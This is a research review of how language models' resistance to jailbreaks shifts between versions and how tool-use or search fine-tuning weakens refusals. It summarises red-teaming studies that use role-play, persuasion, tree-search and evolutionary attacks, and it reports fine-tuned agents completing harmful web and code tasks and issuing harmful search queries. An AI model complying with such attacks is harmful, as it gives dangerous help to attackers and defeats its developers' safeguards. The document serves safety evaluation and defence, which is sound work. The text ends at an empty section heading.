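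Missing values cause a similar problem. For instructions altered with UL2 and no worked examples, the average on the other five datasets seems to rise from 0.094 in March to 0.118 in June. But the March average includes a value of −1.052 from one test on a paraphrase dataset, and that test and one other have no June value. Without those two tests, the March average is 0.123, so the average falls slightly by June.

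Liu and colleagues reported that the June version was generally less robust, but called the measured decline "essentially superficial" because lower clean scores could have produced it. For example, an attack that lowers a model's score by 0.10 produces a drop rate of 0.125 if the clean score was 0.80, but 0.167 if it was 0.60.

This explains the ratio, but it doesn't make the June version a good choice. Liu and colleagues also found that it often scored lower than the March version, both with and without an attack, even in settings where its drop rate had improved. A developer who needs hostile messages sorted correctly cares about the score under attack, and in those cases the March version was better.

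The team also tested the June version with altered instructions found using the March version. Most produced drop rates below 0.1, as the researchers had expected. They did not report matching figures for the March version, so it is unclear how much less effective the attacks became. The result also provides little evidence about new attacks, because repeating the search on the June version might have found changes that worked just as well.

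### Jailbreaks before and after the update

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the questions first plainly and then inside a role-play jailbreak, the most popular in a large public collection. They labelled every reply by hand according to whether it answered the question directly.

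| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Asked with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

If every reply without a direct answer counts as a refusal, GPT-4's clean score rose from 0.79 to 0.95 and its score under attack from 0.22 to 0.69. Its drop rate fell from 0.72 to 0.27. The June version of GPT-4 would pass the three-part test that Liu and colleagues proposed for calling a new version better. GPT-3.5 would fail because it refused fewer plain questions than before. Its score under attack rose from 0 to 0.04, but a difference of four questions in 100 could be chance.

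A larger set of measurements supports the finding that GPT-3.5 barely changed. *Do Anything Now* (2023) covers 55 jailbreaks from online communities and 390 questions. The average attack success rate was 0.685 for the March version and 0.671 for the June version. For 129 jailbreaks from smaller communities, it fell from 0.644 to 0.614. The rates are high partly because the questions include requests for legal and financial advice, most of which the March version answered without any jailbreak. But both versions were tested on the same questions, so their rates are still comparable.

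Jailbreak success rates can change a lot when a provider does change its defences. On the next version of GPT-3.5, from November 2023, the success rate of the 55 jailbreaks fell to 0.103. The researchers suspected an undisclosed safeguard, because the model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working.

The evidence on GPT-4 is more limited because it comes from a single jailbreak. The fall from 78 to 31 percent is far too large to be chance, but that jailbreak was public and popular, so OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 to resist it specifically. Other jailbreaks might have worked as well as before.

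Between March and June, GPT-4 also became less likely to answer harmless questions. Chen and colleagues gave both versions 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. The March version picked an answer 97.6 percent of the time and the June version about 22 percent. Some of the June version's resistance to the jailbreak may therefore have come from a general tendency not to answer.

Another possible cause is that the June version followed instructions less closely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4's success rate at putting a yes-or-no answer in square brackets fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent, apparently because the June version capitalised the answer. Because a jailbreak is also a set of instructions, a model that follows users' instructions less faithfully may resist some jailbreaks without being any better at recognising harmful requests. Chen and colleagues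 suggested that weaker instruction following lay behind many of the changes they measured, but they did not test whether it explained the jailbreak result.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The study caused a stir because of a different result, a reported fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Chen and colleagues reported it in the first version, from July 2023, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

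Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University disputed that reading in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capabilities (what it can do if prompted suitably) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. On this account, an update like the one in June should change a model's behaviour substantially but its capabilities very little.

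Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "not prime". Such a change in a model's default answer lowers its score on an all-prime test from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even if its arithmetic is no worse. They had a similar objection to a reported decline in coding. The June version added formatting marks around its programs, and the test counted those programs as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

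In October 2023 Chen and colleagues published a revision that dealt with both points. Once they removed the extra formatting, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests rose from 52 to 70 percent between March and June. On an even mix of primes and non-primes, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The March version had scored higher because it recognised about 70 percent of the non-primes. The difference from Narayanan and Kapoor's result can be explained by the choice of numbers. Chen and colleagues included numbers with small factors, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. About two-thirds of the non-primes in Chen and colleagues' range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is obvious from the last digit. The March version could evidently spot the easy cases but guessed on the hard ones.

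The distinction between capability and behaviour also matters for the robustness results, because a model may lose points in a classification test only by answering in an unexpected form. The June version was weak on altered questions only when it was given no worked examples, as one would expect if the examples showed the model how to answer. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, because a test may be measuring something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt.

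A model is robust to a jailbreak if it doesn't write the harmful answer, even when it is able to. If an update makes a model comply more often, the model is less robust, even if it could still refuse under a different prompt, because the attacker chooses the prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that changes in behaviour could harm ordinary users, because prompts that developers had worked out by trial and error could stop working overnight. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, similarly described developers coming to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowing and makes the applications they built on it malfunction.

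### Several changes in one release

Where robustness did change, function calling may not have been the cause. The release also made GPT-3.5 more steerable and improved GPT-4 in unspecified ways, and OpenAI was targeting refusal behaviour in new versions. Any of these changes could have affected how the models responded to attacks. OpenAI has not published the training data for either version, so outsiders can't tell which examples it added or how many. Chen and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 had received a stronger "safety layer", but could not check this.

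Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. He suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue, since developers were building on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained function calling in June, so comparing them provides some evidence about its effect. If the training for it had a strong and uniform effect on refusals, both models should have moved in the same direction. Instead, GPT-4 answered fewer of the plain sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 answered more, and only GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak. So function-calling training probably did not cause all of GPT-4's improvement, unless it affected the two models very differently. It could still have had a small effect on both that other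 changes masked.

The robustness tests also did not use function calling. Liu and colleagues sent the models only text to classify, and Chen and colleagues sent only user messages, leaving the system message at its default. Because neither team supplied function descriptions or tool results, their tests could detect only a side effect of the new training on ordinary chat. Whether a model was easier to attack when it had tools to call, or would obey instructions planted in a tool's output, was left untested.

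Chen and colleagues ran one test that resembled tool use, but it didn't include an attacker. They connected the models to a program that searches Wikipedia and expects each request in a set format. GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 22.8 to 14.0. In the example they examined, the March version of GPT-4 had found the right answer but written it in a form that the program couldn't read. Training a model to write structured requests might well help with that, but the test doesn't show what the model would do if a Wikipedia page contained hostile instructions.

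### An experiment that would isolate function calling

To find out what function-calling training does, a researcher would need to control the training. The simplest adequate design trains four copies of the same model: one on function-calling examples, one on examples of good refusals, one on both, and one on neither. Any further training can shift a model's behaviour, so the researcher should add ordinary chat examples until all four copies have had the same amount.

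Suppose the four copies then refuse harmful requests under attack at these invented rates:

| | No refusal training | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| No function-calling training | 50% | 70% |
| Function-calling training | 45% | 60% |

In this example, the update as a whole made the model more robust, raising the refusal rate from 50 to 60 percent. But function-calling training lowered the rate by 5 points on its own and by 10 points when added to refusal training. The comparisons of the March and June versions could not have shown whether function calling had a similar effect or the opposite one, because they had only two of the four cells.

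The researcher would test each copy in ordinary chat, then with function descriptions in the system message, and then with tool results that contain planted instructions. The first test would detect side effects of the training, and the second would show whether the added text changes how the model treats a harmful request. In the third test, copies without function-calling training would need to receive the same tool results as plain text, because otherwise they would never see the planted instructions. The researcher would have to keep any filters identical throughout or switch them off, and run a new attack search on each copy with the same number of tries. Harmless requests would show whether a copy was refusing everything.

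Such a test would have to be much larger than the 2023 tests. A researcher would need about 1,600 independent requests for each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 100 requests, the number Chen and colleagues used, the gap would have to be about 20 points to have the same chance of being detected. Giving every copy the same requests would reduce the number needed. The researcher should also repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same data can turn out differently.

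OpenAI could have run this experiment in 2023, and still could if it has kept the weights and training data. Outsiders can run it only on models whose weights they can download. They would learn whether function-calling training tends to weaken a model's defences, but could only infer its effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

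## How robustness has moved across later model versions

Robustness has both risen and fallen between model versions. Developers have blocked many well-known attacks since 2023, and most leading models now resist those attacks far better than GPT-3.5 did. But new versions have repeatedly been easier to attack than the ones they replaced, at least by some methods or for some kinds of harmful request. Studies reach different conclusions about the overall trend partly because they use different attacks and different criteria for a successful attack.

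### Jailbreaks and altered inputs

In the 2026 journal version of their study, Liu and colleagues compared three successive releases of GPT-3.5: gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 from June 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The middle release, v1106, resisted jailbreaks best but was worst at classifying text, with or without adversarial changes. On film reviews with no changes, it scored 0.189, while the other two scored 0.874 and 0.742. With altered instructions, it scored 0.038, against 0.556 and 0.430.

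Liu and colleagues guess that safety systems OpenAI announced in November 2023 made the model harder to jailbreak and, as a side effect, worse at other tasks. The *Do Anything Now* researchers had also suspected a new safeguard. But the announcement that Liu and colleagues cite introduced GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, so the systems it described may not have applied to the API model.

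A safety system would also have little reason to interfere with ordinary film reviews. The team's inspection of the outputs suggests a simpler explanation, that v1106 often ignored the required answer format. Its score of 0.189 is far below what guessing would earn, so most of its answers probably didn't count. If v1106 was as accurate as the best of the other versions whenever it used the right format, it would have scored 0.189 by using that format only about 22 percent of the time (0.189 / 0.874). On this reading, v1106 had not become much easier to fool, but an application that expected a one-word label would still have stopped working properly.

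To test whether safety training can have such side effects, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then resisted all three of their jailbreak methods better, but did worse on three of the five classification datasets. The side effect is therefore possible, but its cause is unclear. The safety examples may have just made the model less likely to answer with a bare label, and the team did not report a comparison with a copy trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

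Later GPT models showed a similar split between resisting jailbreaks and handling altered inputs. The last of three GPT-4o versions, from November 2024, was the hardest to jailbreak, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the attention jailbreaks were getting that year. It was no better with altered inputs. On a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question, the three versions scored 0.889, 0.881 and 0.830 with altered instructions, in order of release. GPT-4 got better at resisting jailbreaks up to its January 2024 version, but the April version was the weakest against one of the three jailbreak methods and had the lowest classification scores on most datasets.

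Among open models, whether robustness rose or fell in later versions could depend on the model's size and on the attack. The smallest Qwen models became more resistant to jailbreaks as Alibaba upgraded them. Among the 32-billion-parameter versions, the newest refused plainly worded forbidden questions most often but resisted attacks less well than its predecessors. The original 13-billion-parameter Llama resisted one jailbreak method better than its successors did, while Llama 2 was stronger against the other two.

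Liu and colleagues also repeated their classification tests every week from late January 2024, using the general names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. GPT-3.5's scores changed sharply in the week that OpenAI switched that name to a new version, with clean scores falling on three datasets and rising on another. They otherwise fluctuated only slightly, and GPT-4's scores hardly changed throughout. In this period, announced version changes posed a greater risk to developers than silent changes within a version.

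### Setbacks between neighbouring releases

Some of the most recent evidence comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two automated attacks. In tree search, an attacking model rewrites a request several times based on the target's replies. In persuasion, it reframes the request once, without feedback. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the reply was harmful.

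| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only those attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only those attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The attack success rate fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Some of Fable 5's advantage came from returning nothing to 44 percent of attempts. When it did reply, tree search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. For persuasion, however, the gap between the two models was just as wide among attempts that drew a reply. An empty reply does prevent a harmful answer, but every request in the test was harmful, so the results can't show how often each model also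 failed to answer harmless ones.

An important weakness of the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, so part of the increase may reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a stronger attacker should not make any category safer, yet tree search succeeded on 5.5 percent of child-safety requests with Fable 5.1, down from 10.2 percent with Fable 5. Franco also argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both methods about equally, whereas persuasion gained far more. This argument is less convincing, because persuasion allows only one attempt at the wording, so the attacker's writing skill may matter more there than in tree search, which can recover from a poor start. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain. Running the newer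 attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

These results are compatible with Timm and colleagues' finding of no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. A model could go from 3 to 8 percent on Franco's test without coming near the 75 percent threshold that Timm and colleagues used.

Robustness also fell and then recovered across generations of Google's open Gemma models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested each of four generations with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and recombines attacks and keeps the ones that score best. Mitra's success rate is the share of the final set of attacks that drew harmful content.

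| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Harmful requests sent without a search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The first row averages three runs of the search per model, which is too few to establish a difference statistically. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than all three Gemma 2 runs. But six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those completely separate the high results from the low ones, so a split this clear would arise by chance one time in ten. The first version of the paper reported a significant result, which Mitra has since withdrawn as a calculation error. The second row gives some extra support for a difference, because Gemma 3 was also the easiest to misuse when Mitra sent 400 harmful requests unmodified.

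Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training on text. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the most robust of the four generations, so image input doesn't inevitably weaken a model. The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over those generations, and the study can't separate the effect of size from the effects of Google's other changes.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of models from four developers on 726 adversarial prompts, half of which included images, and had people rate how harmful the replies were. The attack success rate rose from 19 to 27 percent between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from 9 to 19 percent between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 percent for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39 to 34 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models.

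The increase for GPT came entirely from prompts with pictures, where the rate rose from 9 to 27 percent. The rate for text-only prompts fell from 30 to 26 percent, so a test using only text would have shown a small improvement. These figures come from the study's appendix. The main text gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models, which would make the increases larger. Ford and colleagues also used 17 raters for the first generation and 12 for the second, so differences in the raters' standards could account for a small part of any change.

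### The long-term improvement

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest among models of the same family.

In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The average success rate was 59.2 percent for GPT-3.5, but 16.8 percent for OpenAI's later o1-mini, 23.2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two attacks that worked more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 worked 0 and 9 percent of the time on o1-mini. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to several developments, including training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. They also checked whether newer models had seen the test requests during training,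 and concluded that this could not explain the improvement.

These gains are large, but not every new release was more robust. Attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models in the survey, succeeded 61.8 percent of the time on average, slightly more often than on GPT-3.5 and much more often than on the earlier Qwen2.5-Max (35.1 percent). One attack that never worked on Qwen2.5-Max worked 95 percent of the time on Qwen3. The survey also compares models from different companies, so the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly reflects their different developers as well as their release dates.

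The security of the code that models write has followed a similar course. Here the attacker targets the finished program, not the model. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested each of 380,800 programs from 32 models in seven families for whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that passed both tests than the first models did.

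Every model family still produces some code that works but is insecure. Among the newest flagship models, the share of such programs ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's models improved a great deal at security, but they improved about as much at writing code that works, so their share barely changed. OpenAI's share fell by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and did not fall further with GPT-5.6 Sol.

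Models can become more robust over the long term despite setbacks. Gemma 4 was harder to attack than Gemma 1, although Gemma 3 had been easier. It is reasonable to say that the industry has made progress since 2023, but the long-term trend is much less useful to a developer deciding whether to accept the next version, because the setbacks in these studies happened between one release and the next.

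### Old attacks and new ones

Mitra's experiments show how two testers could compare the same two models and reach opposite conclusions. Mitra searched for attacks on each Gemma generation, then tried them on the others. A tester who replayed the Gemma 2 attacks would have seen their success rate at drawing out harmful content fall from 19.0 percent on Gemma 2 to below 7 percent on Gemma 3, and might have concluded that the upgrade had made the model safer. But a new search on Gemma 3 produced attacks that succeeded 33.7 percent of the time.

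Huang and colleagues used a prepared set of 660 attack inputs, made by applying 11 published methods to 60 harmful requests. Xu and colleagues also used published methods, though some adapt to the model under test. Developers can study a published attack and train the next model to resist it, so newer models have an advantage on tests of this kind. The improvement is real, since many would-be attackers will copy what they find online, but it is weaker evidence that newer models can resist attackers willing to look for new flaws.

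Franco's results support the same conclusion. Disguising requests with codes and fixed templates succeeded in only 0.17 percent of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. If Franco had used only those attacks, both models would have looked almost unbreakable.

Newer models do not always do better on a fixed set of prompts. Ford and colleagues gave the same prompts to both generations, and the newer GPT and Claude models did worse. Professional testers wrote the prompts for the study, so developers had less chance to prepare for them than for attacks that had circulated for years.

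### Judges and refusals

The rule for counting successes can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack does. Huang and colleagues hand-labelled 330 replies to jailbreak attempts, after excluding those with obvious refusal phrases. They counted a reply as a success only if it fully answered the original harmful question. Their accuracy figures imply that 73 of the replies, or 22 percent, met that standard. An automated judge from one earlier benchmark treated almost any willing-sounding reply as a success and would have put the rate at about 92 percent. A judge from another benchmark missed most of the real successes and would have put it at about 8 percent.

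Using the same judge for every version avoids the worst of this problem, but the ranking can still depend on how strict the judge is. Franco kept the votes of all five judge models and recalculated the success rates for every possible threshold.

| Judges who had to agree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
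| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

If one or two votes were enough to count an attempt as a jailbreak, Opus 4.8 would be the easiest of the three models to jailbreak. At thresholds of three or more votes, Fable 5.1 is the easiest. Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold, so the finding that Fable 5.1 was less robust than its immediate predecessor doesn't depend on the threshold chosen.

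The wording of a reply can also mislead a judge. Franco read a sample of the Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth of the sample began with a refusal or warning, then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that searched for refusal phrases would have counted those attacks as failures.

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which gave success rates of 34 to 69 percent. When Mitra also required the content to be harmful, the rates fell by half or more, but the models stayed in the same order, with Gemma 3 the weakest. A small model judged whether the content was harmful, and a larger one agreed with 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked.

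A model's ability to follow instructions also affects how often attacks succeed. Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models could appear safer than larger ones because they failed to follow complicated attacks and gave irrelevant answers. An update that makes a model more capable can therefore raise the attack success rate even if the model is just as inclined to refuse. Conversely, poor instruction following may have helped GPT-3.5 v1106 resist jailbreaks, but this can't be the full explanation, because v1106 also refused plainly worded forbidden questions more often than the other versions.

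Inferring a trend from two separate studies is risky. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08 to 18.65 percent across the models covered, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The benchmark's previous edition had reported an increase of 19.8 points for text models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cautions against reading the smaller increase as progress in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges all changed between editions.

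### Different harms, different trends

Even when everything else in a test stays the same, robustness can improve for one kind of harm and worsen for another. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, the overall attack success rate fell from 19.0 to 12.3 percent. For cybercrime it fell from 47.2 to 1.9 percent, but for misinformation it rose from 16.7 to 52.8 percent. These category figures vary a lot between runs, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Still, a company worried about hacking and one worried about election rumours could reasonably disagree about whether the upgrade was an improvement.

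Franco found equally sharp contrasts. On criminal and economic requests, persuasion succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 15.7 percent against Fable 5.1. A customer moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 would get a model that was easier to jailbreak on average but more robust on cybersecurity requests, where the success rate fell from 9.2 percent to 1.2 percent. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation.

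In generated code, mistakes sometimes returned after a model family had stopped or nearly stopped making them. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that working programs from GPT-4o never read beyond the end of a block of memory, a classic security flaw, but some from OpenAI's newest models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated errors in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made them more often than any other model of its generation.

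The researchers traced one of these regressions to its source. Some tasks asked for a program that searches a text for a pattern supplied by the user. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote programs that treat the pattern as a regular expression, a more powerful notation for describing text. These programs are more flexible, but an attacker can supply a pattern and a text that together tie up the computer.

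## Whether training a model to use tools weakens its refusals

Training a model to use tools can weaken its refusals, even if none of the training examples is harmful. Researchers have isolated this effect in open models by comparing copies with and without tool training. The trained copy was less safe in several experiments and equally safe in others. Developers can prevent much of the damage by including safety examples in the training.

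### How a model learns to call tools

Developers teach tool use by supervised fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning, or by one after the other.

Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples. Each one contains a request and the reply that the developer wants, such as a call to get_weather with Paris as the location. The training software calculates how probable the model considers that reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. Over the whole set of examples, it tries to minimise

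sum over all examples of −log p(desired reply given the system message and request)

This quantity depends only on the examples. If none of them contain harmful requests, the calculation does not directly reward the model for continuing to refuse such requests.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example reply to copy, software scores the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach models to answer factual questions with a search engine.

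1. The model writes some reasoning and then a search query.
2. The search engine returns passages, which the software adds to the conversation.
3. The model reasons again, then either searches again or gives a final answer.
4. The software compares the answer with the correct one. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 point, a correct answer in the wrong format 0.8, and a wrong answer at most 0.3.
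5. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in its better attempts. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour.

The score doesn't depend on whether a query is harmful, and because all the training questions are harmless, the issue hardly arises during training.

### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that training on ordinary chat data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, one of the two models with which function calling was introduced, on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to rate how harmful the replies were. After training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of replies with the worst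 rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Training on a second dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. New training may overwrite what the model learned in safety training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or repeated training to be helpful may make the model less likely to refuse. They also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but using 1,000 didn't lower it further, and the model remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

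Later work has traced part of the weakness to the first few words of a reply. A model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that every refusal Llama-3.1-8B gave to a set of harmful web tasks began with those two words. After they fine-tuned the model on harmless web tasks, it gave much higher probability to openings that begin the task.

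The fine-tuned model could apparently still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier still picked out phrases such as "hacking tools" in requests that the model went on to carry out. When they strengthened the corresponding pattern of activations, the refusal rate on harmful web tasks rose from 0 to 95.9 percent, but the model also began refusing some harmless tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning had disconnected refusal from the model's ability to recognize harmful requests without erasing that ability.

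### Models fine-tuned as agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and coding, and two commercial models on the coding demonstrations only. The table gives results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
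|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | – | – | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

All five models completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but weaker refusals are only part of the reason. Qwen completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks before fine-tuning and 36 after, even though its refusals rose from 2 to 8. It had previously failed at most of the tasks without refusing them, and fine-tuning made it competent enough to finish many of them. Llama also became more capable, but it refused less often too, with refusals falling from 20 to 5 as its completed tasks rose from 15 to 39.

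The code results are clearer, because refusals fell in all five models. But the drop was only 3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17 for Gemini.

Hahm and colleagues' remedy builds on the finding about first words and doesn't change the model's weights. Starting each of the fine-tuned Llama's replies with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but cut its success on harmless web tasks from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. The researchers therefore had another language model propose 100 openings, and kept the one with the best combined score for refusing harmful tasks and completing harmless ones. For the commercial models, which don't let callers set the start of a reply, they added text to the user's message instead. The method, called Prefix Injection Guard, raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on code tasks, and lowered performance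 on harmless tasks by only 1.8 percent. Even with this method, Llama refused only about 36 percent of harmful code tasks.

### Reinforcement learning for search

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They used two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and let the models search either a copy of Wikipedia or the web. They then gave the original and trained models harmful instructions from public benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest, a judge model scored how firmly each model refused, how safe its answer was and how safe each search query was.

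The training did not seem to weaken refusals of plainly worded requests. The trained Qwen scored 92.5 for refusal and the original 91.8, while the trained Llama scored 97.1 and the original 96.2. The trained models often replaced a harmful request with a harmless search. When asked how to launder money, for example, Qwen searched for the legal consequences of money laundering. But the trained Llama still issued harmful queries in 57.1 percent of cases when it had web access.

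The weakness became obvious when the models issued a search before they could refuse. The trained models tended to issue one harmful query after another until they found an answer, while the original models more often searched for something harmless. Search-safety scores fell by up to 68.6 points for Qwen and 69.6 for Llama. Answer-safety scores fell by up to 31.8 points and refusal scores by up to 23.8.

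Yang and colleagues describe the falls in search safety as relative to the original models, but the largest falls appear to compare scores with and without the early search. If so, they include the effects of both searching early and training. The original models also did badly when they searched early. In a later experiment that seems to use the same condition, the original Qwen scored 36.1 for search safety and the original Llama 27.6, so neither score could fall by almost 70 points. The trained models scored lower than the originals under the same condition, in both model families and with both algorithms, which is better evidence about the effect of training. Search safety also declined during training as accuracy on harmless questions rose.

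Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the reward favours queries that closely match the question, since these tend to find the answer. This works for trivia, but a query that closely matches a harmful request is harmful too. Safety training had taught the original models to change the subject instead.

The researchers also looked for this change inside the models. They averaged the activations at the start of harmful queries and at the start of harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. Shifting the original Qwen's activations along this direction raised its search-safety score from 36.1 to 64.5, so the direction affects which queries the model writes. After 200 training steps, the trained models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as the originals'. In Qwen, the direction was almost unrelated to the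 one that controls refusals, which may be why the refusal scores showed so little sign of the change.

To prevent the shift, Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the reward:

reward = task reward − 16 × (how far the query's activations point in the harmful direction)

The penalty is zero if the activations point the other way. Even with harmless training queries, about 10 percent of Qwen's and 14 percent of Llama's fell slightly on the harmful side, averaging about 0.04. At that value, a correct answer earned 1 − 16 × 0.04 = 0.36 points instead of 1. This reduction was enough to discourage the drift without any harmful training examples. Safety during search returned to the original models' level with almost no loss of accuracy, and each step took 0.3 percent more computing. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect.

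If the original models really scored as low as 36.1 and 27.6 when they searched early, restoring their level is a modest goal. Yang and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to get around the penalty, and they note that tools other than search might behave differently.

### Training that keeps or improves safety

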